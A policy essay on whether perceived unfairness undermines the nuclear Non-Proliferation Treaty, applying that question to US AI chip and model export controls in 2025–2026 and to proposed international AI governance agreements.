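India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory. Brazil made much the same complaint for most of thirty years and then joined. Neither case shows how much the complaint influenced the government's decision, because both governments also had to consider rivals, trading partners and their nuclear industries. Political scientists have tried to separate these influences by comparing many states over many years.

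Advocates of disarmament claim that states comply less with a regime they think unjust, or at least do less to help enforce it. Others argue that resentment makes little difference, and that governments go without nuclear weapons because they feel safe, have an ally's protection or fear sanctions. Scheinman (2021) observes that supporters of arms control generally believe in a link between disarmament and non-proliferation. Each side's view suits the policy it prefers, which is some reason to be cautious about both.

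A government that thinks a regime is unfair might refuse to join, build the banned weapon, reject stricter inspection, decline to back sanctions against a violator, or block new rules. Each of these responses needs its own evidence, because a government can object to every new rule without ever wanting the weapon.

### How a grievance might do damage

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, tried to list every argument for and against a link between the two, grouped under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He compared the arguments' logic but did not test them statistically. The link could be direct, if a nuclear power's weapons frighten another state into building its own, or indirect, if states that feel cheated stop helping to enforce the rules and so make it easier for someone else to build a bomb.

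Knopf thinks fairness is the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation. In the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a short version of the argument, he points out that non-nuclear states are being asked to accept new duties while the nuclear states have not met their old ones. People who feel unfairly treated may refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would benefit them. In a common laboratory experiment, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Many people reject a small share. The parallel is loose, because officials in a foreign ministry have more at stake and more time to calm down.

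Knopf expects the effect to be modest. He also warns against testing it by counting warheads, because non-nuclear governments care more about whether the nuclear states mean to keep their weapons indefinitely. An American president could therefore dismantle thousands of old warheads and get little credit for it.

Tannenwald and Harald Müller both take complaints about justice seriously as a cause of conflict over the rules. Müller and Carmen Wunderlich edited a 2013 volume of case studies on the subject, *Norm Dynamics in Multilateral Arms Control*. Such studies can show how a complaint comes up in a negotiation and how diplomats handle it. They are less able to show what would have happened without the complaint, particularly when a government has another reason to take the same position. For example, Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, interprets India's files as national interest presented as idealism.

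### States that join may never have wanted a bomb

Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and very few of its non-nuclear members have gone on to build a bomb. Pessimists argue that most of them joined because they had no intention of building one, so the treaty did not cause their restraint. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, sets out this dispute and leans towards crediting the treaty, mainly because inspections make cheating easier to detect.

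Its companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why the data cannot easily settle the question. Some governments never wanted a bomb and give up nothing by joining. Others want one but join under pressure, then find that inspectors make a secret programme too risky. Still others regret a previous government's decision to join but fear the alarm that leaving would cause. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, but all three look alike from outside, and a government that wants a bomb has every reason to hide it.

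Researchers call this a selection problem, and it affects treaties of all kinds. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. States that accept the rule mostly keep it. But once von Stein allowed for unobserved reasons for accepting it, the legal promise itself seemed to have little effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed the statistics. They also argued that a treaty can attract mostly willing states and still restrain them afterwards. That seems right for nuclear weapons, since a government that doesn't want a bomb today may want one after a war or a change of leader. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, makes the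 related point that giving up the option is a sacrifice for every state, because nobody can foresee a country's future security.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed the selection problem for the nuclear treaty in a 2016 article, "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?". They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. According to CSIS, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

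Matching can only account for factors that researchers can observe. If a leader secretly fears a neighbour, that fear may both keep the country out of the treaty and lead it to start a weapons programme, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the difference to the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. There are also few weapons programmes to study, and historians disagree about when some of them began, so reclassifying a few can change the findings. The result is still the best statistical evidence that treaty membership restrains states.

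Fuhrmann and Lupu's study provides little evidence about fairness, however, because it compared treaty members with non-members. Testing whether resentment weakens the treaty would require comparing contented members with resentful ones. No group of non-nuclear states received a fairer version of the same treaty, but governments differ in how much they mind the terms, and the nuclear powers' behavior changes from one decade to the next.

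Treaties with equal terms offer a partial substitute, but states choose whether to join those too, and security still influences the choice. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, examined when and why the 109 eligible states ratified regional bans on nuclear weapons. States were less likely to ratify if they were involved in military conflicts or had nuclear-related resources, and more likely if they expected conflict with a nuclear power. The last result makes sense if governments hoped nuclear powers would promise not to use the weapons against them, as they had promised Latin America. Rethink Priorities' *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation* is pessimistic about the chances that countries now doing what the 2017 ban forbids will ratify it.

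### Sanctions, protection and American pressure

According to Brown University's Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries began bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the following decades. Miller attributes the drop to American policy. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries seeking the means to make a bomb, which made the threat of sanctions believable.

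Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions are more effective than their record suggests, because the threat of them deters governments from starting weapons programmes. A government that depends on the United States for trade or protection expects to lose a great deal, so it never starts. The governments that do start are mostly isolated ones with little to lose. Sanctions seldom stop them, and these public failures give sanctions a poor reputation. Treaties, by contrast, look more effective than they are, because the states that join are the willing ones.

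Miller tested this on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using new data on American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Both countries faced serious threats and had begun weapons work, but gave it up under American pressure. Reviewing Miller's later book in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, Julia Macdonald found its emphasis on sanctions from the mid-1970s onwards convincing.

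Even so, a country that depends on the United States usually has American protection too. It may go without a bomb because it fears losing that protection or because the protection makes a bomb unnecessary, and it is hard to tell which from measures of dependence. Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018) studied West Germany, Japan, South Korea and several smaller cases, and concluded that both alliances and American coercion had done less than analysts assumed. Lanoszka does agree with Miller that preventing a programme is easier than stopping one, and that the United States gets its most useful leverage from other countries' economic or technological reliance on it.

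American officials tend to stress protection. An advisory board to the State Department, quoted by the Arms Control Association, called US assurances "the single most important reason many allies have forsworn nuclear weapons". The board cited evidence from diplomatic channels, but allied diplomats who want US protection to continue have a reason to credit it for their restraint. If the board is right, American disarmament could encourage proliferation by making allies nervous. Knopf's research on security assurances suggests that this risk is manageable, because allies judge a promise more by consultation, military cooperation and the general state of relations than by the number of American warheads.

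Pressure also helps explain why states accept rules they dislike. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), attributes most of the regime's growth to decades of American effort. States that were doing well in the American-led order needed little persuading, while others required high-level diplomacy, inducements or threats. Bell et al. (2023) likewise put American material power first among the foundations of successful non-proliferation policy. But Gibbons also counts the deepening division over disarmament among the threats to the regime.

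The permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 is the clearest case of pressure overcoming a complaint about fairness. In *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, Ruzicka, Egeland and Craig argue that American dominance after the Cold War let the United States entrench a regime that many governments considered unjust. Only 84 of the treaty's 140 parties had attended the 1990 review conference. American officials expected most of the absentees to support them, so they proposed moving the 1995 meeting from Geneva to New York, where more small countries keep diplomats. The US Department of Energy paid for Palau's representative to fly in. President Clinton sent stern messages to Egypt and to Mexico, just after an American aid package had rescued Mexico's economy. 174 states took part, and none forced a vote.

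Ruzicka, Egeland and Craig regard the concessions of 1995 as mostly a way for the losing side to save face. This view undervalues the promised test ban, which helped end the five recognised powers' nuclear tests even though it never became law. Many governments also wanted to keep the treaty for their own safety. Still, several states that had called a permanent treaty unjust accepted one within a month, which is hard to explain if a sense of injustice reliably leads states to refuse.

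### Coercion depends on willing states

Some writers describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a grand bargain that states join because they benefit, and others as a cartel that the superpowers impose. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) argue that neither account is enough, and combine the two in a mathematical model of how states decide whether to seek nuclear weapons. In their model, most governments would rather have no bomb, provided that their neighbours have none either. A few want one regardless, and if they succeed, their neighbours will reconsider. The superpowers therefore have to coerce those few, and have to do it together, because neither wants to restrain its own allies while the other lets its allies arm. They can manage this only if most states comply willingly.

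Suppose the superpowers are willing to restrain at most five countries at once. They can manage three determined countries, but if resentment adds four more, they won't restrain them all, and other governments lose part of their reason for holding back. Perceived unfairness could therefore be dangerous even if it changes the minds of only a few governments. This is an inference from the model, and nobody knows how close the real regime is to such a limit. Coe and Vaynman's data concern a different question, how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

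Historians have questioned parts of this account. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017), a set of scholars' reviews, Leopoldo Nuti argues that the superpowers began to cooperate because the Soviet Union had become able to strike the United States and both wanted stability in Europe. Coe and Vaynman give more weight to the trouble that newly nuclear allies, France and China, had caused. The theory also fits the Cold War better than the period after it. France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined the treaty after the Soviet collapse, when only one superpower remained to coerce other states.

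Petrovics (2026) reports that nuclear cooperation between the great powers has collapsed, although it would still serve all their interests. If these powers now coerce other states less, or less consistently, the regime needs more states to comply willingly. Sanctions are also weaker when a government doubts that they will end, because it then has little reason to give up a weapons programme. Miller (2019) therefore recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful.

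States also respond to how others behave. Kaplow (2014) used data on violations of the nuclear regime and found strong evidence that the regime's past record of compliance affects later compliance. A government that sees others cheating may stop believing that its own restraint will be matched. This resembles a complaint about fairness, but a government with no resentment or interest in justice could reach the same conclusion.

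### Inspection, sanctions and new rules

CSIS lists five countries as having tried to cheat inside the treaty: Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Iran. All had hostile relations with the United States, Israel or both. Iran complains often about discrimination, but so do dozens of governments that have never sought a bomb. With so few cases, a small effect of grievance would be easy to miss, but security is the more obvious explanation for all five.

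Few advocates of disarmament claim otherwise. David Shorr, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, expected American cuts to win more international support for pressure on Tehran and Pyongyang, not to change minds there. *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* (Ford, 2010) calls this kind of argument the "credibility thesis". Christopher Ford, who had represented the United States in non-proliferation talks under President George W. Bush, thought the first years of President Obama's disarmament policy had shown that the thesis was wrong.

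UN Security Council votes on Iran give Ford some support. The Council voted unanimously to impose the first sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006 and to tighten them in March 2007, although the Bush administration had left the missile defence treaty and opposed the test ban. In June 2010, two months after Obama signed New START, a tougher resolution passed with 12 votes. Brazil and Turkey voted against it and Lebanon abstained. But Brazil and Turkey had just negotiated their own nuclear deal with Iran and did not want it disregarded, so three votes cannot settle the question. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments also look at which treaties a violator has joined, because its memberships suggest whether punishment is likely to work.

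Governments differ more on whether to accept stricter inspection. Brazil links its refusal of the Additional Protocol to disarmament, although it also has commercial and naval secrets to protect. Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the treaty. Yet Indonesia and South Africa, which have criticised the nuclear powers just as persistently, brought protocols into force. A grievance may give a government that already dislikes inspections a better reason to refuse them, but many aggrieved governments accept them.

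The complaint appears most often when states resist new obligations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the nuclear powers had carried out at most four of the thirteen disarmament steps agreed in 2000, which strengthened non-nuclear states' case against tighter safeguards. The 2005 review conference, held during Bush's presidency, failed. The May 2010 conference, held after Obama had promised to work for disarmament, adopted a plan, but it only encouraged states to accept the Additional Protocol. New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*, also by Ford, accepts that the atmosphere may have improved but finds no favourable change in policies or behaviour.

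Commercial interests complicate this evidence. A country that hopes to enrich uranium one day has a financial reason to oppose limits on enrichment and will probably describe them as unfair. The failed conference of 2026 is also hard to interpret. BASIC, a British-American research group, looks beyond the dispute over Iran and says governments now treat the treaty's duties as separate, so neglecting one no longer seems to endanger the others.

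| Outcome | Apparent effect of perceived unfairness | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | May delay some states, but security and pressure usually matter more | Fair, mostly from case histories |
| Building weapons | No clear effect | Good on sanctions and membership, but few direct tests of grievance |
| Accepting stricter inspection | Probably contributes to a few refusals | Thin, because refusers also have other motives |
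| Backing sanctions | Little sign of one | Thin, with few votes to compare |
| Agreeing to new rules | Likely, and most visible here | Fair, but mixed with commercial interests |

Losing the ability to agree on new rules would be serious, because much of the regime's strength comes from rules that governments added after 1970, as Asterisk recounts.

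## US controls on AI chips and models by country and nationality, 2025 to 2026

The United States acted alone when it limited other countries' access to AI chips in January 2025 and when it barred foreigners from two AI models in June 2026. Nuclear exporters, by contrast, had to agree among themselves before they could change their rules. The United States could act alone because the best chips, and several of the best models, are American or depend on American technology. The government dropped the chip limits two days before companies had to comply with them, and lifted the model ban after 18 days.

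### Three groups of countries

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to other countries, including several in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Smugglers then moved to Southeast Asia. In the last week of President Biden's administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for different countries.

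Eighteen allies could keep buying almost freely: Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and eleven other European countries. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could still expect a refusal. Everyone else, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, fell into a middle group with limits on how much computing power they could import. This group included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Yemen.

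The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had a reasonable security case. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not buy at home. American agencies also expected the next generation of models to help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons and help skilled attackers break into computer systems. The Bureau wanted to keep the largest chip clusters where theft and resale were least likely. It also hoped that delaying the spread of each generation of models would give developers time to find its dangers and build protections.

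### How much a country could buy

The rule measured chips in units of "total processing performance", which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when the Bureau wrote the rule, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Each middle-group country could import 790,000,000 units in total from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives the figure as 49,901 and estimates their cost at roughly $1.25 billion.

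| Limit for the middle group | Processing units | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer each year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap for 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country cap with an American security agreement | Up to 1,580,000,000 | Up to 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

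The cap was looser than its headline figure because it excluded small orders and chips bought by companies that the Bureau had approved in advance. A company from the middle group could apply for approval to build in a particular country if it met strict security rules and disclosed its ties to China. Companies from the United States and the eighteen allies could get a single approval for most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

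CSIS points out that the same allowance would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,000 of the newer GB300s. Either set of chips would provide as much computing power as the 49,900 H100s. But the leading developers were building larger clusters every year, so a country with a fixed allowance would have fallen further behind them.

The Bureau explicitly set approved companies' allowances at a level about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced model. The allowances were to rise each quarter in 2025 and 2026 and again for 2027. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its non-nuclear members any nuclear weapon, however old, the Diffusion Rule let middle-group countries have AI but tried to keep them about a year behind the most advanced models.

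The country cap was also the same for every middle-group country, so it allowed about one chip for every 180 people in Switzerland and one for every 29,000 in India. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the cap would cover much of the commercial use in most countries, but India would reach it quickly.

### Limits on copying models abroad

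The rule also restricted model weights for the first time. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and the Bureau would normally refuse one for destinations outside the allied countries. The same limits applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

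The Bureau gave two reasons for controlling model weights more strictly than chips. A thief who gets one copy can send it anywhere, and someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. The Bureau did not control published weights because small companies and independent researchers depend on them. It also exempted any unpublished model weaker than the best published one, since withholding it would achieve nothing. The controls would therefore have loosened automatically as published models improved.

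The rule placed no new limits on hosted access, so customers abroad could still use the most advanced models over the internet. It also exempted foreigners who worked for American or allied companies. The rule was meant to give other countries much of the benefit of advanced AI while keeping the weights and the largest clusters in a few places.

### Objections from the middle group

Polish officials protested publicly. The European Commission complained that the rule had divided the European Union by leaving some members, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, outside the allied group. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel slighted, "and bitterly so", after their strong support for American security policy since the invasion of Ukraine. India and Israel also complained about being left out, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Switzerland's government asked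 Washington for an explanation.

CSIS thought Malaysia would lose most economically from the rule, because it was on course to rank third in the world for data centres, partly by renting space to Chinese companies such as ByteDance. But some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia stood to gain, because they already needed an American licence for any advanced chip and the rule would have let them buy small quantities without one.

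A defender of the rule could argue that few middle-group countries were ever likely to train a leading model, but CSIS says that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". CSIS seems right about resentment, but less so about security, since a country with no plans for a leading model could still be a useful base for smugglers. The more damaging criticism is that the rule did not mention any path into the allied group, although a government could double its cap by signing a security agreement. The Carnegie Endowment, which favoured keeping a system of country groups, wanted the United States to offer countries promotion to weaken the impression that it meant to exclude the Global South permanently.

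### Withdrawal without a replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Bureau said the rule would have burdened American companies, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Those countries had made similar complaints about their status, but American chip and cloud companies had also lobbied hard against the rule, so it is unclear how much the foreign complaints influenced the decision.

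No general replacement followed in the next year. The older controls stayed in place while the administration negotiated separately with governments it wanted as partners, beginning that month with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A few days before the withdrawal, the Carnegie Endowment had warned that such bargaining could overwhelm American officials with dozens of negotiations and thousands of licences. Bargaining could also favour countries for what they can trade rather than for being unlikely to misuse the chips.

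In January 2026 the administration relaxed the rules for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and introduced a review of each case instead. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100 and more memory. Chinese companies could now apply for chips as powerful as those the United States had proposed to ration to Poland a year earlier.

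The old rule also remained in the regulations. A copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still included instructions for exporters applying under the country allowances. Middle-group countries were free of the cap only because American officials had chosen not to enforce it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, gave a small group of partners a preview of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The preview was part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up so that partners could repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners.

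Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop every foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

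Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, calls the order the first export control on particular AI models. It reversed the approach of the Diffusion Rule, which had restricted copies of the weights and left hosted access open. The order also applied by citizenship, so it covered Canadian engineers working for American companies, whom the Diffusion Rule had expressly exempted.

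The administration worried that attackers could exploit the weakness to use the model's full abilities in cyberattacks. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed the company for not taking the problem seriously. People close to Anthropic denied this and described a first call in which officials gave no details and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

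Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. The company accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but under a law with a fair and open process. It later reported that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

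If Anthropic's test results are correct, the order withheld an ability that was already widely available. But officials had to decide before those tests were finished, and the model had reached a very large public within three days. If the weakness had been as serious as they feared, a few days' delay could have done lasting harm. That risk is a good reason for a temporary shutdown but a poor reason to restrict access by nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same weakness. Export law may explain why officials used nationality. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, and it gave officials a power they could use the same day.

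### Who got access back

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had added a filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

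Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the American government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. It announced on 1 July that access to both models was restored, but did not list the foreign organisations that had regained access to Mythos 5.

Access to Mythos matters because it was a defensive tool. If a hospital in Lyon runs the same software as one in Boston, but only the American hospital's suppliers can search it for flaws, the French hospital depends on them to share what they find. Restricting such a model to trusted partners is sensible because attackers could use it to find the same flaws. But Anthropic chose the partners and the American government could overrule it, while the countries that needed the protection had no part in either decision.

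The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, as DW reported when the controls on Anthropic ended.

### Allies look for other suppliers

The order treated close allies the same as other countries. European governments, companies and research institutions in Project Glasswing lost access without notice, according to The Next Web (2026). Britain asked the White House for an exception and was told there was "zero chance". Days earlier, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

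A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). The Commission had used nearly the same words about the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. In India, technology executives urged companies to treat the episode as a warning about relying on foreign models (*Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access*, 2026).

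French politicians called for more support for Mistral, the leading European developer. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European suppliers. But there is little evidence so far that the order caused a lasting shift. The European Union had published its main plan for reducing dependence on foreign technology, the Tech Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* notes that President Trump will have left office before many of its measures take effect. Europe lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them, according to The Decoder. Most customers also regained access to their American models before they could have switched.

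Open-weight models are the quickest alternative, and the best of them are Chinese. A government can download one and run it on its own machines, where no foreign official can switch it off. This protects it against an order like that of June 2026, but not against a chip cap like that of January 2025, because it still needs chips to run the model. The government would also depend on a Chinese company to publish the next version. CSIS had predicted that the Diffusion Rule would push middle-group countries toward these models and make China the leading backer of open models. The June order gave those countries another reason to adopt them, and also gave a reason to allies who had been exempt from the chip caps.

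In Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws that had led to the order. This suggests that the Chinese alternative had come close on at least one task.

### The dispute over distillation

American developers argue that Chinese companies came so close partly by learning from American models. Anthropic and OpenAI have between them accused companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training one's own model on them. This requires only the kind of hosted access that the Diffusion Rule had left open, not the stronger model's weights.

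Training one model on another model's answers is common in the industry and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from doing it to build competing models. Companies that accuse rivals of this benefit from the accusation, because it makes the rivals' own work look less important. Outsiders have no good way to measure how much of a model's ability came from another model's answers.

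If distillation explains much of the Chinese progress, hosted access is a less secure way to share AI than it appears, because a supplier that cuts off a customer can't take back the answers it has already sold. Suppliers could check customers' identities and watch for suspicious volumes of requests, but this would also burden honest foreign customers. Cutting off whole countries would be simpler, but it would remove the main benefit the Diffusion Rule had left them. Those countries might still get some of that benefit, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. A country without access to an American model could download a free Chinese one trained on the American model's answers.

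### The two measures against the five questions

| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the obligations the same for all? | No, three groups of countries | No, but all foreigners had the same status |
| Do the possessor's duties have dates and checks? | The United States owed other countries nothing | None, though Anthropic made promises to the American government |
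| What do others receive? | Chips up to a cap, and hosted access that suppliers could end | Nothing while it lasted |
| Who decides? | Four American departments, which invited public comments only once the rule was made | The Commerce Department, in a letter to one company |
| Can a state's status change? | Caps could double, but there was no stated path to the allied group | Not by anything a state could do |

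The Diffusion Rule does better on most of these. A government could read it to work out what its companies could buy for three years and how to get more. The Bureau would normally approve applications within the cap, which made access more predictable than under the private deals that followed. But access was never a right, and the United States could change the terms by itself. The withdrawal of the rule shows how quickly it could do so, even if most countries welcomed that change.

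The June order was more equal in that it put Canada and China in the same position. This did not reassure US allies, who had accepted American controls on other countries partly because they trusted the United States to treat them differently. They took equal treatment to mean that their cooperation had earned them nothing.

The countries excluded by the Diffusion Rule and the June order had not agreed to anything, unlike those excluded under the nuclear bargain. The United States could restrict them without their consent, but it had no promise from them to rely on if they found another supplier. Neither case shows whether fairer terms would have improved compliance, because nobody ever had to comply with the Diffusion Rule and the June order bound one American company, which obeyed within hours. Foreign complaints had no visible effect on how long the order lasted. It ended after Anthropic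 had satisfied American officials about its safeguards.

Resentment could do more damage in countries whose help the United States needs. US controls on China depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the machines for producing advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that if the United States restricted its close allies too, those two governments might refuse further controls or drop existing ones. That would let Chinese chipmakers catch up sooner, and countries that could not rely on American chips would have a good reason to buy Chinese ones.

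## Proposed AI agreements and what they offer states without advanced AI

Researchers have drafted several alternatives to controls that one country imposes by itself. These would offer states without advanced AI something in return for accepting limits, or at least fix the limits in advance. Most would let the leading AI powers keep building, but one would stop them too.

To compare the proposed agreements, suppose a middle-income state has a national cluster of 1,000 H100 chips, shared by its universities and ministries, and no company that builds frontier models. If the chips run at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 12 days. A run of 10²⁶, the size at which the Diffusion Rule began to restrict model weights, would take more than three years. The cluster is large enough to train useful national models but far too small to train frontier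 ones.

### A club of possessors

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think that AI governance may need a foundation like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under their version, "NPT+", a few major powers would keep advanced AI, stop it from spreading further, and agree among themselves on norms for using it. They would also compensate other states, for example with hosted access to their models.

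Starting there has practical advantages. Export controls do not need the consent of the countries they restrict. Great powers like a rule that protects their lead, and they have less to fear from cheating, because the tenth state to get a dangerous technology upsets the balance of power much less than the first. Tracking goods between countries is also less intrusive than watching what a rival does inside its laboratories.

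NPT+ is vague about how much computing power the example state could have, which is what matters most to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest tracking chips and limiting large concentrations of computing power outside the major powers, but they give no figure, so 1,000 chips might be above or below the limit. The state would learn little about the major powers' own work, since those powers might have to make only modest disclosures, such as their military doctrines.

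The plan also assumes that a country can enjoy the benefits of AI without holding the dangerous inputs. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that a regime restricting chips will be "difficult or impossible to construct" if the chips an economy needs are also sufficient for advanced AI. They also expect pressure from the regime's own members, who will want to supply friendly countries, and from those members' companies, which will want customers. CoCom, the Western committee that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, gave way to the looser Wassenaar Arrangement after the Cold War.

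In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) aim more narrowly to keep advanced chips from terrorists and small pariah states by treating the chips "like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Trusted buyers could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, use cameras to confirm that the chips were still there, and verify the disposal of old ones.

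Under this system, the example state could buy chips as long as the exporters trusted it, and it would face no fixed limit on training. Cameras would monitor its data centre, and it would have no vote. The great powers would not face the same inspections. They would restrain one another by threatening sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres, if a rival seemed close to dominance. A small state could not make such threats, so it would have to hope that the large ones kept each other in check.

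Most governments do not think of themselves as pariahs, so they would probably find this easier to accept than a permanent division into two classes. But the exporters would decide who counted as a pariah, and a state they refused could not appeal.

### Chips in return for regulation

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace and offers more to states without advanced AI. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most states willing to accept the terms could join. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping chips and high-risk models from non-members that might undercut the first two commitments.

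A central body would issue safety standards, and members would write them into national law. The body's experts would inspect members, members would evaluate one another, and the most powerful members would keep using their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

The example state does better under this framework than in a club of possessors. The framework would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, so it would leave out most of what the state's universities train. The state could buy chips, help negotiate the standards and send experts to assess other members, perhaps including the United States. O'Keefe also wants the countries that receive benefits to be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share.

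The proposal leaves open how members would vote. The United States could hurt almost any member by withholding chips, while few could do the same to it. O'Keefe expects allies to want procedures that check the strongest members. Requiring consensus would do that, but it would also let any one member block a decision. Updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists need every member's agreement, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked them.

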